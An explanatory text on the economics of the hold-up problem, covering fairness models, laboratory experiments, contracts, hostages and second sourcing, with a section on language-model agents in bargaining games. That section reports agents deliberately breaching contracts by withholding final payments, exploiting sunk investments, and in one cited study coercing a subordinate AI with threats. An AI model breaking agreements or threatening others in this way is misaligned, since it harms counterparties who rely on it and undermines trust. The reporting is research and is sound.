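### Sellers who refuse

The other half of Fehr and Schmidt's model concerns a seller who dislikes being behind. If the seller has already spent the 60 kronor, it accepts an offer x out of 100 when

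x ≥ 100α / (1 + 2α)

With an α of 1, the seller refuses anything below about 33, so the buyer's best offer rises from 1 to about 33. A buyer that commits to a price in advance has the same reason to offer that much, because it would lose the deal if it committed to 20. A seller known to refuse low offers therefore has some protection against committed demands as well as ordinary hold-up.

But the lowest acceptable offer stays below 50 however large α is, so it does not recover the 60 the seller invested. It stays below 50 because refusing also leaves an unequal result, with the seller down 60 and the buyer at zero. The cost of investing does not appear in the formula because the seller loses it either way. Ellingsen and Johannesson show that if the buyer's β is known to be below one half, the seller's aversion to unfairness alone never makes investment worthwhile.

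To deter a low offer, refusal also has to hurt the other side. Dufwenberg, Smith and Van Essen (2009), in *Hold-up*, imagine an artist who spends $2,000 worth of time on a portrait that the sitter has agreed to buy for $5,000. The sitter values it at $8,000 but calls it ugly and offers $1,000. An angry artist can destroy the portrait. A tutor can't retaliate this way, because the student has already learned the lesson and keeps its value without paying.

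Dufwenberg, Smith and Van Essen (2013), in the published version of *Hold-up*, turned the two cases into games with small payments. If the investor stayed out, both players received $2. If the investor invested and the partner honoured the deal, both received $5. The partner could instead hold up the investor, who then chose whether to accept or refuse. If the investor accepted, the investor received $1 and the partner $9. If the investor refused, the investor received nothing and the partner received $2 in the portrait game or $10 in the tutoring game. Sixty students at the University of Arizona each played one of the games five times, with random rematching between rounds.

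| | Portrait game | Tutoring game |
|---|---|---|
| Investors who invested | 57 of 75 | 30 of 75 |
| Partners who then held them up | 37 of 57 | 27 of 30 |
| Held-up investors who refused | 14 of 37 | 0 of 27 |

The power to destroy the portrait nearly doubled investment, but most partners still tried hold-up. It earned them $6.35 on average, compared with $5 for honouring the deal. Investors would have had to refuse more than about 57 per cent of the time to make hold-up unprofitable, but they refused 38 per cent of the time. Investing paid an average of $2.16 in the portrait game, barely more than staying out, and only $1.40 in the tutoring game.

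A willingness to refuse offers can even cause hold-up when the person refusing is not the investor. Suppose an investor makes the only offer, and can raise the joint value from 100 to 120 by cutting its own outside option from 60 to 20. A selfish partner would accept almost nothing, so the investor would invest and keep nearly all of the 120. But a partner who insists on half of the gain over the outside option leaves the investor with 80 if it doesn't invest and 70 if it does. The investor therefore doesn't invest, and the joint gain of 20 is lost. Participants in a laboratory game of this kind invested less than half the time.

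### Promises and threats

In theory, an unenforceable message should make no difference. In some Stockholm sessions, Ellingsen and Johannesson let the buyer send the seller a written message before the investment decision. In others, the seller could send one along with the decision.

| | No message | Message from buyer | Message from seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers who invested | 14 of 40 | 16 of 30 | 21 of 33 |
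| Average offer, in kronor | 49 | 70 | 63 |
| Investor's average profit, in kronor | −13 | 9 | −6 |

Investing was profitable on average only when the buyer could write to the seller. Of the 16 investments in those sessions, 10 followed an explicit promise to give the seller 70 or 80 kronor, and all of those buyers kept their promises. Seven other buyers made similar promises, but their sellers did not invest.

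Sellers' threats were much weaker. Nine sellers wrote that they would refuse anything below a stated amount. Five buyers offered less anyway, and four of those sellers accepted. One of the four had threatened to refuse anything below 80 but accepted 30.

The increase in investment was statistically significant for sellers' messages but not for buyers' messages. The comparison with the silent sessions is less reliable, because the students in the sessions with messages came from seminars and were paid less to take part. The contrast between promises and threats does not depend on that comparison, but it is based on only ten investments that followed a promise and five challenged threats.

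Ellingsen and Johannesson explain the contrast by adding a dislike of breaking one's word to Fehr and Schmidt's model. Suppose breaking a promise feels as bad as losing 10 kronor, the buyer has a β of 0.4, and the seller has an α of 1. The buyer has promised 80, but the seller would accept 33. Each krona the buyer keeps is worth only 0.2 to it, because keeping the money also widens the gap in earnings, which the buyer dislikes. Breaking the promise would be worth about 9 kronor to the buyer but feel as bad as losing 10, so the buyer pays 80.

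Each extra krona is worth 3 to the seller, because it also reduces the buyer's lead. A seller who has threatened to refuse anything below 80 would still accept 37. The same dislike of inequality makes a fair promise easier to keep and a threat harder to carry out. The seller's threat raises the buyer's best offer by only about 3 kronor.

In *Why do people keep their promises?*, Vanberg (2008) concludes that people value keeping a promise for its own sake, and not only because they don't want to disappoint someone who is counting on them. Vanberg designed an experiment to separate these two motives and found that changes in what people thought others expected could not account for the effect of promises.

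Anger may make some threats more credible than the Stockholm results suggest. In *Threats*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2019) model anger that depends on what a person expected to happen. In their model, a message that changes expectations can therefore make a threat of costly punishment believable.

### A price that people feel entitled to

A contract can affect people even when it leaves the buyer legally free to offer any price. In *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?*, Hoppe and Schmitz (2011) ran an experiment with 960 participants. It included the earlier adaptation game, in which a seller can spend 8 (here in euros) to raise a unit's value to the buyer from 10 to 22. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* lists the results for four treatments in which each pair played once.

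| Contract | Predicted investment | Pairs with high investment | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 22 of 53 | 41.5% |
| Fixed price of 15 | No | 15 of 64 | 23.4% |
| Option at 15 | Yes | 50 of 55 | 90.9% |
| Renegotiable option at 15 | No | 43 of 64 | 67.2% |

The shares count every pair, including those where someone declined to take part or sign. The fixed price did worse than no contract. A seller who adapts under it gives up 8 to turn the buyer's loss of 5 into a gain of 7. Some sellers did this, but a buyer had to trust the seller to adapt before signing.

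A concern for equal payoffs can explain why 41.5 per cent of pairs invested without a contract. For an adapted unit, a price of 15 gives each side a profit of 7. For an unadapted unit, a price of 5 gives each side 5. Suppose a fraction q of buyers pay these fair prices and the rest pay nothing. A seller who cares only about money then adapts if

15q − 8 > 5q

or when more than 80 per cent of buyers are fair. Some sellers may be that optimistic.

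The renegotiable option doesn't change this calculation. A fair buyer uses the option to pay 15 for an adapted unit, but would have offered 15 without it. A selfish buyer lets the option lapse and offers nothing. A seller who refuses unfair divisions has the same reason to refuse them with or without the lapsed option. Because the buyer can set the price after the investment in both treatments, models in which people care only about the two final payoffs predict the same rate of investment in both, but the actual rate was 26 percentage points higher with the option.

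Hoppe and Schmitz attribute the difference to the contract serving as a reference point for what each side feels entitled to. A seller who would otherwise have taken a low offer without complaint may resent it after signing a contract that mentions 15, which makes refusal more likely. But a selfish buyer earns 7 by using the option and 17 if the seller accepts an offer of 5, so it should make the low offer unless it expects a refusal at least 59 per cent of the time. Some buyers probably also felt that they owed the seller 15.

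In a theory that Oliver Hart and John Moore published in 2008, people "shade" when they get less than they feel entitled to, which means they do what the contract strictly requires but less well than they could. A contract with a fixed price gives them little reason to be disappointed. If the contract allows a range of prices, the seller may feel entitled to the top of the range and resent a price near the bottom.

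In a 2011 experiment by Ernst Fehr, Oliver Hart and Christian Zehnder, buyers chose between a fixed price and a range within which they would later set the price. Sellers could then lower the quality at a small cost to themselves. The range allowed trade to continue if the seller's costs rose, but sellers lowered quality much more often under it than under a fixed price. A buyer may therefore earn more by paying above the lowest price the contract allows. This protects sellers from low prices only if they still have some control over quality after the buyer sets the price.

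Erlei and Reinhold reran the experiment and added a treatment in which buyers did not choose the type of contract. They again found reference-point effects in both treatments, but the pattern of shading differed substantially from the original. Sellers also behaved differently depending on whether the buyer had chosen the contract. Erlei and Reinhold suggest that sellers see the choice as a kind or unkind act and as a signal of the buyer's intentions. The evidence is therefore stronger for some effect of contracts on entitlement than for the particular account of shading.

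### Can sharing norms survive?

The prevalence of fair-minded people is puzzling if they earn less than selfish ones. In 2002 Tore Ellingsen and Jack Robles offered one explanation by replacing backward induction with a model of slow social learning. In their model, members of a large population meet in pairs, mostly choose what has worked in the past, and occasionally try something else. After an investment, both sides name a demand at the same time, and each gets what it asked for if the demands are compatible.

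If partners customarily take so much that investing is unprofitable, nobody invests. Nobody then learns how partners would divide the proceeds, so beliefs about the division can change without costing anyone money. If enough people believe that an investor would keep a large share, a few trial investments succeed and others copy them. Once investment is common, people regularly bargain under the new custom, and anyone who demands more than it allows loses the deal. Efficient investment therefore tends to outlast the custom that prevents it. Thomas Tröger reached a similar conclusion the same year in a separate model, in which the investor's sunk cost affects how people come to divide the proceeds.

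The result depends on how people bargain. Ellingsen and Johannesson note that when the buyer makes a single offer, as in their experiment, the same method rules out very few outcomes. Students also don't seem to arrive with a custom suited to simultaneous demands. In Ellingsen and Johannesson (2004), *Is There a Hold-up Problem?*, investment was low and demands often clashed when the players could not communicate. Letting one side send a message helped, and most successful deals were fair.

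Vengefulness may instead survive because it deters others. Dufwenberg and colleagues cite models in which a taste for costly revenge spreads for this reason. It deters others only if they can recognise a vengeful person, or meet enough vengeful people to be cautious with everyone. Otherwise, people who are willing to refuse a demand lose money by refusing without having deterred it.

### From students to firms

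The sums in these experiments were small. The artist's revenge in the Arizona game cost the investor $1, and the Stockholm investors risked about $8. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a seller who refuses less than a third of 100 kronor would also refuse less than a third of a million, but the experiments did not test this. A business that has to pay its staff may accept a very unfair offer that a student would reject.

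Experiments with students do not necessarily overstate how kind people are. Ellingsen and Johannesson thought their students were, if anything, more selfish than the people on whom Fehr and Schmidt based their estimates. The subjects also met anonymously and only once, so they had no reputation to protect. Concern for reputation would give real trading partners another reason to behave well.

Dufwenberg and colleagues argue that firms are no less fair or vengeful than individuals, because individuals run them and business leaders can have strong emotions too. But a firm can choose who bargains for it. A buyer that sends a negotiator who doesn't mind unequal results will get better terms from a seller who has already invested. If sellers know about the negotiator beforehand, fewer of them will invest. An AI agent instructed only to maximise profit could put its owner in the same position.

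## How language-model agents play the hold-up game

In October 2026, Junwei Yao and colleagues had two language models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, trade with each other in the adaptation game described earlier, in which a seller can spend $8,000 to raise a unit's value to one buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. They told each agent to maximise the profit of the company it represented, and reported the experiment in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*.

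### Five sets of rules and 1,440 games

Yao and colleagues wrote 96 short business scenarios. In one, a vendor can fit a water-treatment unit to the filter collars in a particular aquarium's tank walls. Half of the scenarios used the original amounts and half tripled them. The agents played each scenario once under each of five sets of rules and in three pairings: Opus selling to Sol, Sol selling to Opus, and Sol trading with itself. They saw each other's moves but not the reasons for them.

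Four of the five sets of rules came from Hoppe and Schmitz's experiment. The fifth had no contract, but the instructions gave $15,000 as a commonly quoted price for such units. This tested whether a non-binding figure would change behaviour.

| Rules | Games in which the seller adapted | What usually happened |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0 of 288 | Sale for $1,000 or less |
| No contract, $15,000 named as a common price | 0 of 288 | Sale for $1,000 or less |
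| Fixed price of $15,000 | 0 of 288 | Buyer refused to sign |
| Option at $15,000, with no later offer allowed | 288 of 288 | Sale at the option price |
| Option at $15,000 that the buyer can replace with its own offer | 0 of 288 | Sale for $1,000 or less |

The firm option worked slightly better between agents than between people, 90.9 per cent of whom had invested under it. The renegotiable option had no effect between agents, although two thirds of human pairs had invested under it. One Opus seller explained its choice under that option: "Adapting would cost 8 with no revenue gain, so I don't adapt."

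Before deciding, each seller estimated its revenue with and without adaptation. Under the firm option, the estimates were on average $15,000 higher with adaptation. They were less than $300 higher when the buyer could set the price.

No seller adapted when the price was open, so these games could not show what a buyer would have paid for an adapted unit. Yao and colleagues therefore tested separate buyer agents in 768 trials, with both adapted and unadapted units. No buyer offered more than $1,000 for an adapted unit, although it was worth $22,000, or $66,000 with the tripled amounts. No buyer used the renegotiable option. A seller that adapted and then accepted such an offer would have lost nearly everything it had spent, so the sellers' low expectations were accurate.

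In the Stockholm experiment, buyers offered investors almost half of the value on average. The language-model agents neither offered a fair share nor expected one. An investment was safe only when the buyer could not reopen the terms.

### Whether the agents were following the payoffs

Yao and colleagues ran a further 1,152 games to test whether the instruction to maximise profit explained these results. They removed it for half of the agents and stopped asking sellers to estimate their revenue, since the question might have prompted the calculation. Sellers still adapted in every game with a firm option and in none with a renegotiable option or no contract.

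The agents still knew they were buying or selling for a company, and one of the two versions of the instructions still described the payoffs as profit. The models therefore bargained hard without being told to, but nobody tested how they would play if told to be fair.

Alternatively, the models may simply have remembered the textbook answer, that an option protects an investment. With the original numbers, a seller would make the right choice by following either of two crude rules: adapt if the option price is above the cost of adapting, or adapt if the option price is above the value of the unadapted unit. Yao and colleagues ran 384 games with new numbers, half of them under conditions that reversed the original answer.

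In one case, adapting cost $8,000, the unadapted unit was worth $14,000 and the option price was $10,000. The buyer would pay $10,000 for the unadapted unit, so adapting would only have cost the seller money. Under the first rule, the seller should adapt, but none of the 48 sellers in games of this kind did.

In another case, the unadapted unit was worth $17,000, the option price was $21,000 and adapting cost $30,000. Adapting would have won the sale at a loss of $9,000. A seller following the second rule would have adapted, but again none did. This test was weaker because most pairs never signed such a pointless contract. Only nine games reached the decision, all with an Opus seller, so the second rule remains untested for Sol.

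### When the investor sets the price

Yao and colleagues also tested the prediction that an investor who can set the price invests efficiently. They made the buyer the investor and had it deal with a simple pricing program. In one scenario, a film studio could choose among four levels of preparing its stage for a motion-capture supplier.

| Level of preparation | Value of the supplier's service | Cost of preparation | Value less cost |
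|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $80,000 | $0 | $80,000 |
| 1 | $145,000 | $15,000 | $130,000 |
| 2 | $167,500 | $30,000 | $137,500 |
| 3 | $172,500 | $45,000 | $127,500 |

If the studio's agent names the price, the program accepts anything from $500 up, and the agent should choose level 2. If the program names the price, it demands all but $500 of the value, so the agent should prepare nothing, and the two sides lose $57,500 of joint gain.

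Opus and Sol chose the best level in all 768 of their decisions. They also paid only $500 whenever they set the price.

Two smaller models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, nearly always recognised that they should invest nothing when the program set the price. They did much worse when they set the price themselves. The best possible profit averaged $137,000, and they fell short of it by the following amounts.

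| Model | Information given | Average loss | Part due to the price it named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Rules only | $88,900 | $69,500 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Rules and the program's reaction | $37,200 | $33,800 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Rules only | $31,800 | $18,400 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Rules and the program's reaction | $5,100 | $0 |

Most of the remaining loss came from choosing the wrong level. Luna often offered far more than the program would have accepted. Telling Luna how the program would reply cut the loss by more than half, so some of the overpayment came from failing to predict the reply. But Luna still overpaid when it was told that the program would take $500. That could be a mistake or a leaning towards sharing, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two.

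All these games were one-shot, with exact payoffs and only a few possible moves. Sol took part in every game between two agents, so Opus never played itself. Yao and colleagues suggest that repeated dealings and reputation could make renegotiable contracts useful again.

Other models may also behave differently. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas, where each player gains by letting the other down. But *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that seven of eleven models gave more to a common pool as a game went on, whereas people typically give less. In the ultimatum game, only one model in twelve had an average offer that matched the human average of 40 per cent.

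### Agreements that nobody enforces

Real contracts take time to carry out, and one side usually performs before the other. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with a caterer and a customer. Their contract runs for eleven weeks, alternating between payment and production, and only the other side's reaction stops either from breaking it.

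The agents were Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, and they were instructed to maximise their own payoff. Sajja and colleagues tested whether the agents honoured agreements by pairing them with programs under 180 ready-made contracts. One program honoured the contract for as long as the agent did. Agents broke the contract first in 16 to 90 per cent of games against this program, depending on the model and its role.

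GPT-5.6 Sol, playing the customer, had the highest rate. It typically withheld the last payment once all the food had arrived, when the caterer had no further deliveries to hold back. This is a plain breach rather than a demand for new terms, but it exploits sunk costs in the same way. Withholding the payment raised the customer's average payoff to about 6 per cent above that of a customer program that kept to the agreement.

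Making contracts easier to fulfil did not reduce breaches. A preliminary analysis of the agents' reasoning classed 94 per cent of customers' breaches as deliberate, compared with 56 per cent of suppliers'.

Breaches fell sharply, to between 3 and 13 per cent, when Sajja and colleagues told the agents not to break a contract first, or told them that they would deal with the same partner again. In the adaptation game, by contrast, removing an order to be selfish had changed nothing. The order to keep promises was costly for suppliers, whose profits fell well below those of the supplier program that kept its word. A company may therefore be tempted to leave the order out, and a trading partner that cannot see the agent's instructions has little reason to rely on them.

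In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested enforcement by software as an alternative, using a board game called CT-Bench. Two players cross a grid of red and blue squares, paying a chip of the matching colour for each step, but one starts with red chips and the other with blue. They can promise to pay for some of each other's steps. After one player has paid for its partner, the partner may refuse to pay in return.

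Six models, mostly older or smaller than those in the other experiments, each played against a copy of themselves on 80 boards. On average they broke 32 per cent of their promises, but the rate ranged from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen-3-30B.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, a program made the agreed payments automatically, and a player without the necessary chip scored zero. The players' combined score rose from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other's help, both reached the goal in 79 per cent of games, up from 61 per cent without a contract.

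In another version, a language model read the players' negotiation at every move and decided whether their agreement covered that move. Both players reached the goal in only 46 per cent of games on those boards, fewer than with no contract. These agreements covered about as many squares as the automatic ones, but the players more often treated them as sufficient and made fewer of the extra trades they still needed.

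On some boards, only one player could reach the goal alone. Automatic contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68 per cent and did not significantly change the stronger player's. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models were unable to exploit a strong position, since about half of these contracts had each player pay for the same number of squares.

The stronger player did better when the contract was about points. Each player could promise the other up to 20 points for reaching the goal, and stronger players that made take-it-or-leave-it offers gained an average of 7.4 points more than they gave away. They may have made such offers mainly when their position was already good, so the tactic itself may account for only part of that gain.

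### What share an agent can expect

When language models bargain, an investor's share depends partly on which company's model each side uses. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between a seller's agent and a buyer's agent, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The agents had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low.

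The agents reached a deal 98.9 per cent of the time, and the deals captured 95.4 per cent of the possible gain before delay costs. But they took about three rounds on average, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25. The agents kept only 66 per cent of the possible gain after the delay costs that Liang and Xu had set.

When the same model played both sides, the buyer received an average of 40 per cent of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen models. The seller therefore kept an average of 60 per cent with OpenAI's models and 30 per cent with Qwen. In the earlier example with v = 20√i, where the investor spends 100θ², a seller expecting those shares would invest 36 and 9 respectively. The comparison is only illustrative, because nobody invested before these negotiations.

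A more capable model did not always win a larger share. The strongest Qwen model kept only 27 per cent when it sold to the leading models of the other two companies.

The agents' patience affected their shares more than the choice of model did. Liang and Xu told both agents how much each of them lost by waiting, and these figures accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in shares that the design could explain. A company could therefore try to gain a larger share by giving its agent a figure lower than the company's real loss from delay. In the experiment the other side always knew the figure, but a real counterparty would need some reason to believe it.

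The weakest models also made a more basic error. In 19.2 per cent of their negotiations, one side accepted a contract that lost it money, despite instructions to reject such offers. Unlike a hold-up victim, that side could have refused and lost nothing. The strongest models never made this error.

### Final offers and threats

The closest test of a committed demand comes from the adaptation game. In 864 games the buyer made a single offer that the rules did not let it improve. Almost all of these offers were for $1,000 or less, and the sellers accepted every one. But none of those sellers had adapted, so they had no loss to resent. Nobody has seen how one of these agents would respond to an offer of $1,000 after spending $8,000 to adapt. People in that position sometimes refuse out of anger.

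None of these bargaining experiments let an agent choose to bind itself first and prove that it had, so they cannot show whether agents would seek that advantage or whether a seller would prepare for it.

Models seem less likely to back down in an ongoing conflict. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes 21 simulated nuclear crises between versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2. After one side used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated in only 4 of 28 cases. These were attacks rather than threats, and the other side could still make further moves, so the result is weak evidence about how models respond to a single final offer. But the models did judge each other's credibility. In one game, Claude concluded from GPT-5.2's earlier retreats that GPT-5.2 lacked resolve, and GPT-5.2 did consistently do less than it signaled.

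In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent treat a threat to burn money exactly like an equally severe threat to harm its owner. They wrote 101 scenarios in which an agent must decide whether to give in to a threat. Simply asking for this behavior in the prompt worked much less well than further training or splitting the task into separate steps. The training experiments used GPT-3.5, and newer models may follow such an instruction more closely.

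Some models make threats without being told to. In *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* (2026), Compassion in Machine Learning put models in charge of a subordinate AI that refused a task, and found that their behavior differed clearly by developer. Anthropic's models made no threats, so the risk an agent faces may depend on which company built its counterparty.

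## Hostages, bonds and second suppliers

A buyer can reassure an investor by giving up the right to reopen the terms, or by giving the investor a hostage, which in economics means something of value that a party loses if it breaks its word. Williamson (1983) argued in *Credible Commitments* that buyers have their own reasons to offer a hostage.

### How a hostage lowers the price

Suppose a buyer orders a part and decides later whether to take delivery, once it knows what the part is worth to it. That value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. With general-purpose equipment, the producer spends $48 on the part, and only if the buyer takes it. With specialised equipment, the producer spends an unrecoverable $10 in advance and another $30 if the buyer takes the part. Producers compete for the order, so the price just covers their expected costs. The dollar figures are invented,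 but the reasoning follows the version of the model in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*.

Without a hostage, a producer with specialised equipment loses its $10 whenever the buyer cancels, so it has to recover that money from the orders that go through. It breaks even at a price of $50, because the buyer then takes delivery half the time and each delivery brings in $20 more than the remaining cost. The buyer would do better with the general-purpose equipment at $48.

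Now suppose the buyer posts a hostage worth $10 to both sides, and the producer keeps it if the buyer cancels. The producer recovers its $10 investment either way and can charge $40. Cancelling costs the buyer $10, so the buyer takes delivery whenever the part is worth more than $30, the remaining cost of making it.

| Arrangement | Price | Chance of delivery | Buyer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
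| General-purpose equipment | $48 | 52% | $13.52 |
| Specialised equipment, no hostage | $50 | 50% | $12.50 |
| Specialised equipment, $10 hostage | $40 | 70% | $14.50 |

The hostage makes the specialised equipment worth using, and the buyer gets the whole benefit. The result is the same as if one firm owned both businesses.

Assets other than cash deposits can also serve as hostages. For example, a franchise chain may require its franchisees to rent their sites from it on short leases. A franchisee who lets quality slip can then lose the site and any unrecoverable money spent on it.

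### Commitments and threats

Williamson contrasts credible commitments, which support an exchange, with credible threats, which one side makes to gain a pre-emptive advantage. A firm that builds a specialised plant to keep a rival out of its market is making a threat. Commitments and threats both usually rest on irreversible, specialised investments, because nobody would believe either if its maker could easily undo it. A buyer that has given a hostage would lose by cancelling, whereas a publisher that has bound itself to pay no more than $4,000 would lose by agreeing to a higher price, even a reasonable one.

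Commitments can also hurt outsiders. Williamson gives the example of suppliers who form an alliance against their buyers.

### A bond for the printing press

With 200 days left on the press owner's contract, as in the earlier example, the publisher could gain $400,000 by forcing the price down to $3,500. If it has posted a bond of $450,000, which it forfeits by paying less than $5,500 or leaving early, it would lose $50,000 overall by doing so. Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, gives the general condition:

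K > T − R

where K is what the hostage is worth to the party that posts it, T what that party gets by breaking its word, and R what it gets by keeping it. The bond can shrink over time, since with 100 days left the publisher could gain only $200,000. But a $450,000 bond would not be enough if the second publisher closed down at the start and put almost $600,000 at stake.

The publisher might instead commit to a low price and ask the owner to waive the bond. If the owner refuses, it can collect the bond and earn $400,000 from the second publisher over the 200 days. Whether it agrees therefore depends on how much the bond is worth to the owner, which may be less than the $450,000 it is worth to the publisher.

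| Bond's value to the owner | Owner's total if it refuses | Lowest price at which it would waive the bond | Owner's gain from a faked breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $400,000 | $3,500 | None |
| $300,000 | $700,000 | $5,000 | None |
| $450,000 | $850,000 | $5,750 | $50,000 |

If the bond is worth the full $450,000 to the owner, the owner will refuse any price cut, even if it weighs only the consequences of its present choice. But the owner would earn only $800,000 if the publisher kept its word, so the bond also gives the owner a reason to make the publisher appear to break its word.

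### How hostages fail

*The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* calls this danger contrived cancellation. The hostage's holder might withhold information or do only the minimum the contract requires until the other side breaches, and such conduct is hard to prove. One answer is to offer a hostage that the holder doesn't want, so Williamson suggests that a king who loves two daughters equally should send the ugly one.

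However, an unwanted hostage gives the holder no compensation. In the example with the part, if the $10 hostage were worthless to the producer, the buyer would still lose it by cancelling. The price would be about $45.50 and the buyer's expected gain about $10.80, which is less than with no hostage.

Either side may also misjudge how much the other has at stake. A supplier can claim to have spent more on special equipment than it has, and then seize a bond based on the false figure. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* describes how King Stephen of England held John Marshal's son as a hostage but overestimated how much the boy's safety mattered to his father. Marshal broke his word, and Stephen spared the boy. A hostage gives no protection if the giver can bear to lose it or the holder will not carry out the penalty.

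Someone must also decide whether a breach has occurred, and honest parties can disagree about this because contracts are incomplete. Williamson suggests using an expert arbitrator, or having both sides put specialised assets at risk so that each has something to lose.

A hostage can reasonably be only so large, because whoever posts it might lose it by accident. In Raub's example, an employer pays for an employee's training, and the employee must repay the cost if they leave early. If the employee could also lose this hostage through illness, a very large one would not be worth posting.

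### Evidence from experiments and from Romania

A hostage can also work as a signal. An employee who buys a house near a new job makes leaving more expensive, although the house is worth nothing to the employer. Raub shows that posting such a hostage can reveal who intends to stay, but only if those people lose less by posting it than others do. An employee expecting an outside offer has more to lose by moving near the new job, because the move would weaken their position in negotiations with the other firm.

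*Hostages as a Commitment Device* (Raub and Keren, 1993) tested a model of hostage posting on a set of scenarios, and *Resolving social conflicts through hostage posting* (Keren and Raub) studied the idea in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Reviewing this work and later experiments, Raub concludes that hostages encourage trust much more when the holder receives compensation. In the simplest theory compensation shouldn't matter, because a large enough hostage already guarantees good behaviour, but people may want insurance in case it does not.

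Evidence from real firms is less direct. *Caveat Venditor*, by Murrell and Păun, used a 2001 survey of 254 Romanian firms covering 423 transactions. Credit was scarce, and only 6 per cent of buyers paid more than half the bill before delivery, so sellers were usually the ones exposed to hold-up.

In Murrell and Păun's model, a hold-up leaves each side with half of the final revenue, whatever each has spent. Suppose the revenue is 100, the seller has spent 50 and the buyer 10. Each expected a profit of 20, but after a hold-up the seller makes nothing and the buyer makes 40. If the buyer had spent 30, each would have expected a profit of 10, so the seller would have lost only 10. The buyer's investment acts as a hostage, so the seller has less need of a detailed contract.

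The survey supported this prediction. Contracts were more detailed when the seller had made a relationship-specific investment and less detailed when the buyer had. But simple regressions did not show this contrast, which appeared only after Murrell and Păun accounted for firms choosing their investments and contracts together. Their main correction assumes that a firm's industry and the number of possible trading partners affect contracts only through investment, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption.

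### Licensing a competitor

A second supplier protects the investor by giving it somewhere else to buy if the first supplier demands more. According to TechSpective's *AMD Rising Fixing the Long Term Problem* (2019), IBM wanted more than one source of processors for its personal computer because a supply problem before the holidays could ruin a year's sales. Intel therefore licensed its design to AMD.

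Farrell and Gallini (1988), in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, explain why a monopolist might welcome such a rival. Customers who must pay to set up a new product fear that the seller will then raise the price. Suppose a chip is worth $50 to a customer in each of two years and costs $10 to make, and the customer must first spend $60 adapting its products. In the second year a monopolist would charge the full $50. The customer would therefore lose $10 even if the first year's chip were free, so it stays away. If a licensed rival will drive the second-year price down to $10, the customer will pay up to $30 in the first year, and the monopolist can make a profit of $20.

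If adapting cost only $30, the monopolist would not need a rival. It could charge $20 in the first year and $50 in the second, for a total profit of $50. Farrell and Gallini likewise find that committing to competition is profitable when setup costs are large but typically unnecessary when they are small.

Shepard (1987), in *Licensing to Enhance Demand for New Technologies*, applies similar reasoning to quality, which buyers often cannot specify in a contract. A single supplier has little reason to keep quality high once buyers depend on it. Licensing a second supplier makes the two compete on quality, which can raise demand enough to make licensing profitable even if production becomes more expensive. Shepard based parts of the model on the semiconductor industry.

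Competition does not protect every investor. Felli and Roberts (2015), in *Does Competition Solve the Hold-up Problem?*, model a market in which buyers and sellers invest before the buyers bid for sellers. A buyer need only bid enough to beat the runner-up, so it keeps the full return on its own investment. A seller receives only what the runner-up would have paid. If an improvement costs the seller $8 and is worth $10 to the winning buyer but $7 to the runner-up, the seller will not make it.

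The loss is often small, but it can spread. A buyer who expects to end up without a seller does not invest, and so is a poor runner-up for the weakest seller. That seller may then not invest either, which discourages the buyer it trades with from investing. This buyer is the runner-up for the next seller, so the failure to invest can continue up the market.

### Taking work to another AI platform

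Developers who build AI agents on someone else's platform face the same danger. They may spend months connecting an agent to suppliers' systems and building a record of completed tasks, and the platform can then raise its fees or send customers to its own agent. Xie (2026), in *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms*, asks how much it would help if developers could take this work elsewhere.

In the basic model, the platform sets its fees after the developer has invested and leaves it only what it could earn by moving. If each unit of investment would earn r elsewhere, and investing e units costs ce²/2, the developer chooses

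e = r/c, with r = r₀ + μpq

where r₀ is what a unit would earn elsewhere without any transferable record, p the share of the record the developer may take, q the share the new platform recognises, and μ the value of a fully recognised record. In Xie's illustrative figures, r₀ is 0.8, μ is 2 and c is 4. If the new platform recognises everything, investment rises from 0.2 with no portability to 0.7 with full portability.

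A platform may allow some portability voluntarily, because more investment gives it more business to charge for. In one of Xie's calculations, the platform profits most at 42 per cent portability, which roughly doubles investment to 0.41, but the socially best level is higher. If the new platform recognised only half of the transferred record, investment would fall to about 0.31. Each platform may also wait for the other to pay for a compatible system, in which case neither builds one.

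A promise to keep fees fixed would also protect developers, but it would stop the platform from raising them when computing costs rise. Portability leaves the platform free to change its fees. However, it also lets rivals benefit from work done on the first platform, private data may leak, and a record earned with one model may be misleading after the model changes. If moving causes enough duplication or security risk, a platform can allow too much portability. The developer also remains exposed if the new platform can withdraw its recognition after the move.

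### What an AI agent could post

The simplest bond for an AI agent would be money from its owner, held in escrow by a third party. If the investor receives the money after a breach, it is compensated but may be tempted to fake a breach. If a program destroys the money instead, as in Holden and Malani's scheme, the investor has no such temptation but is not compensated.

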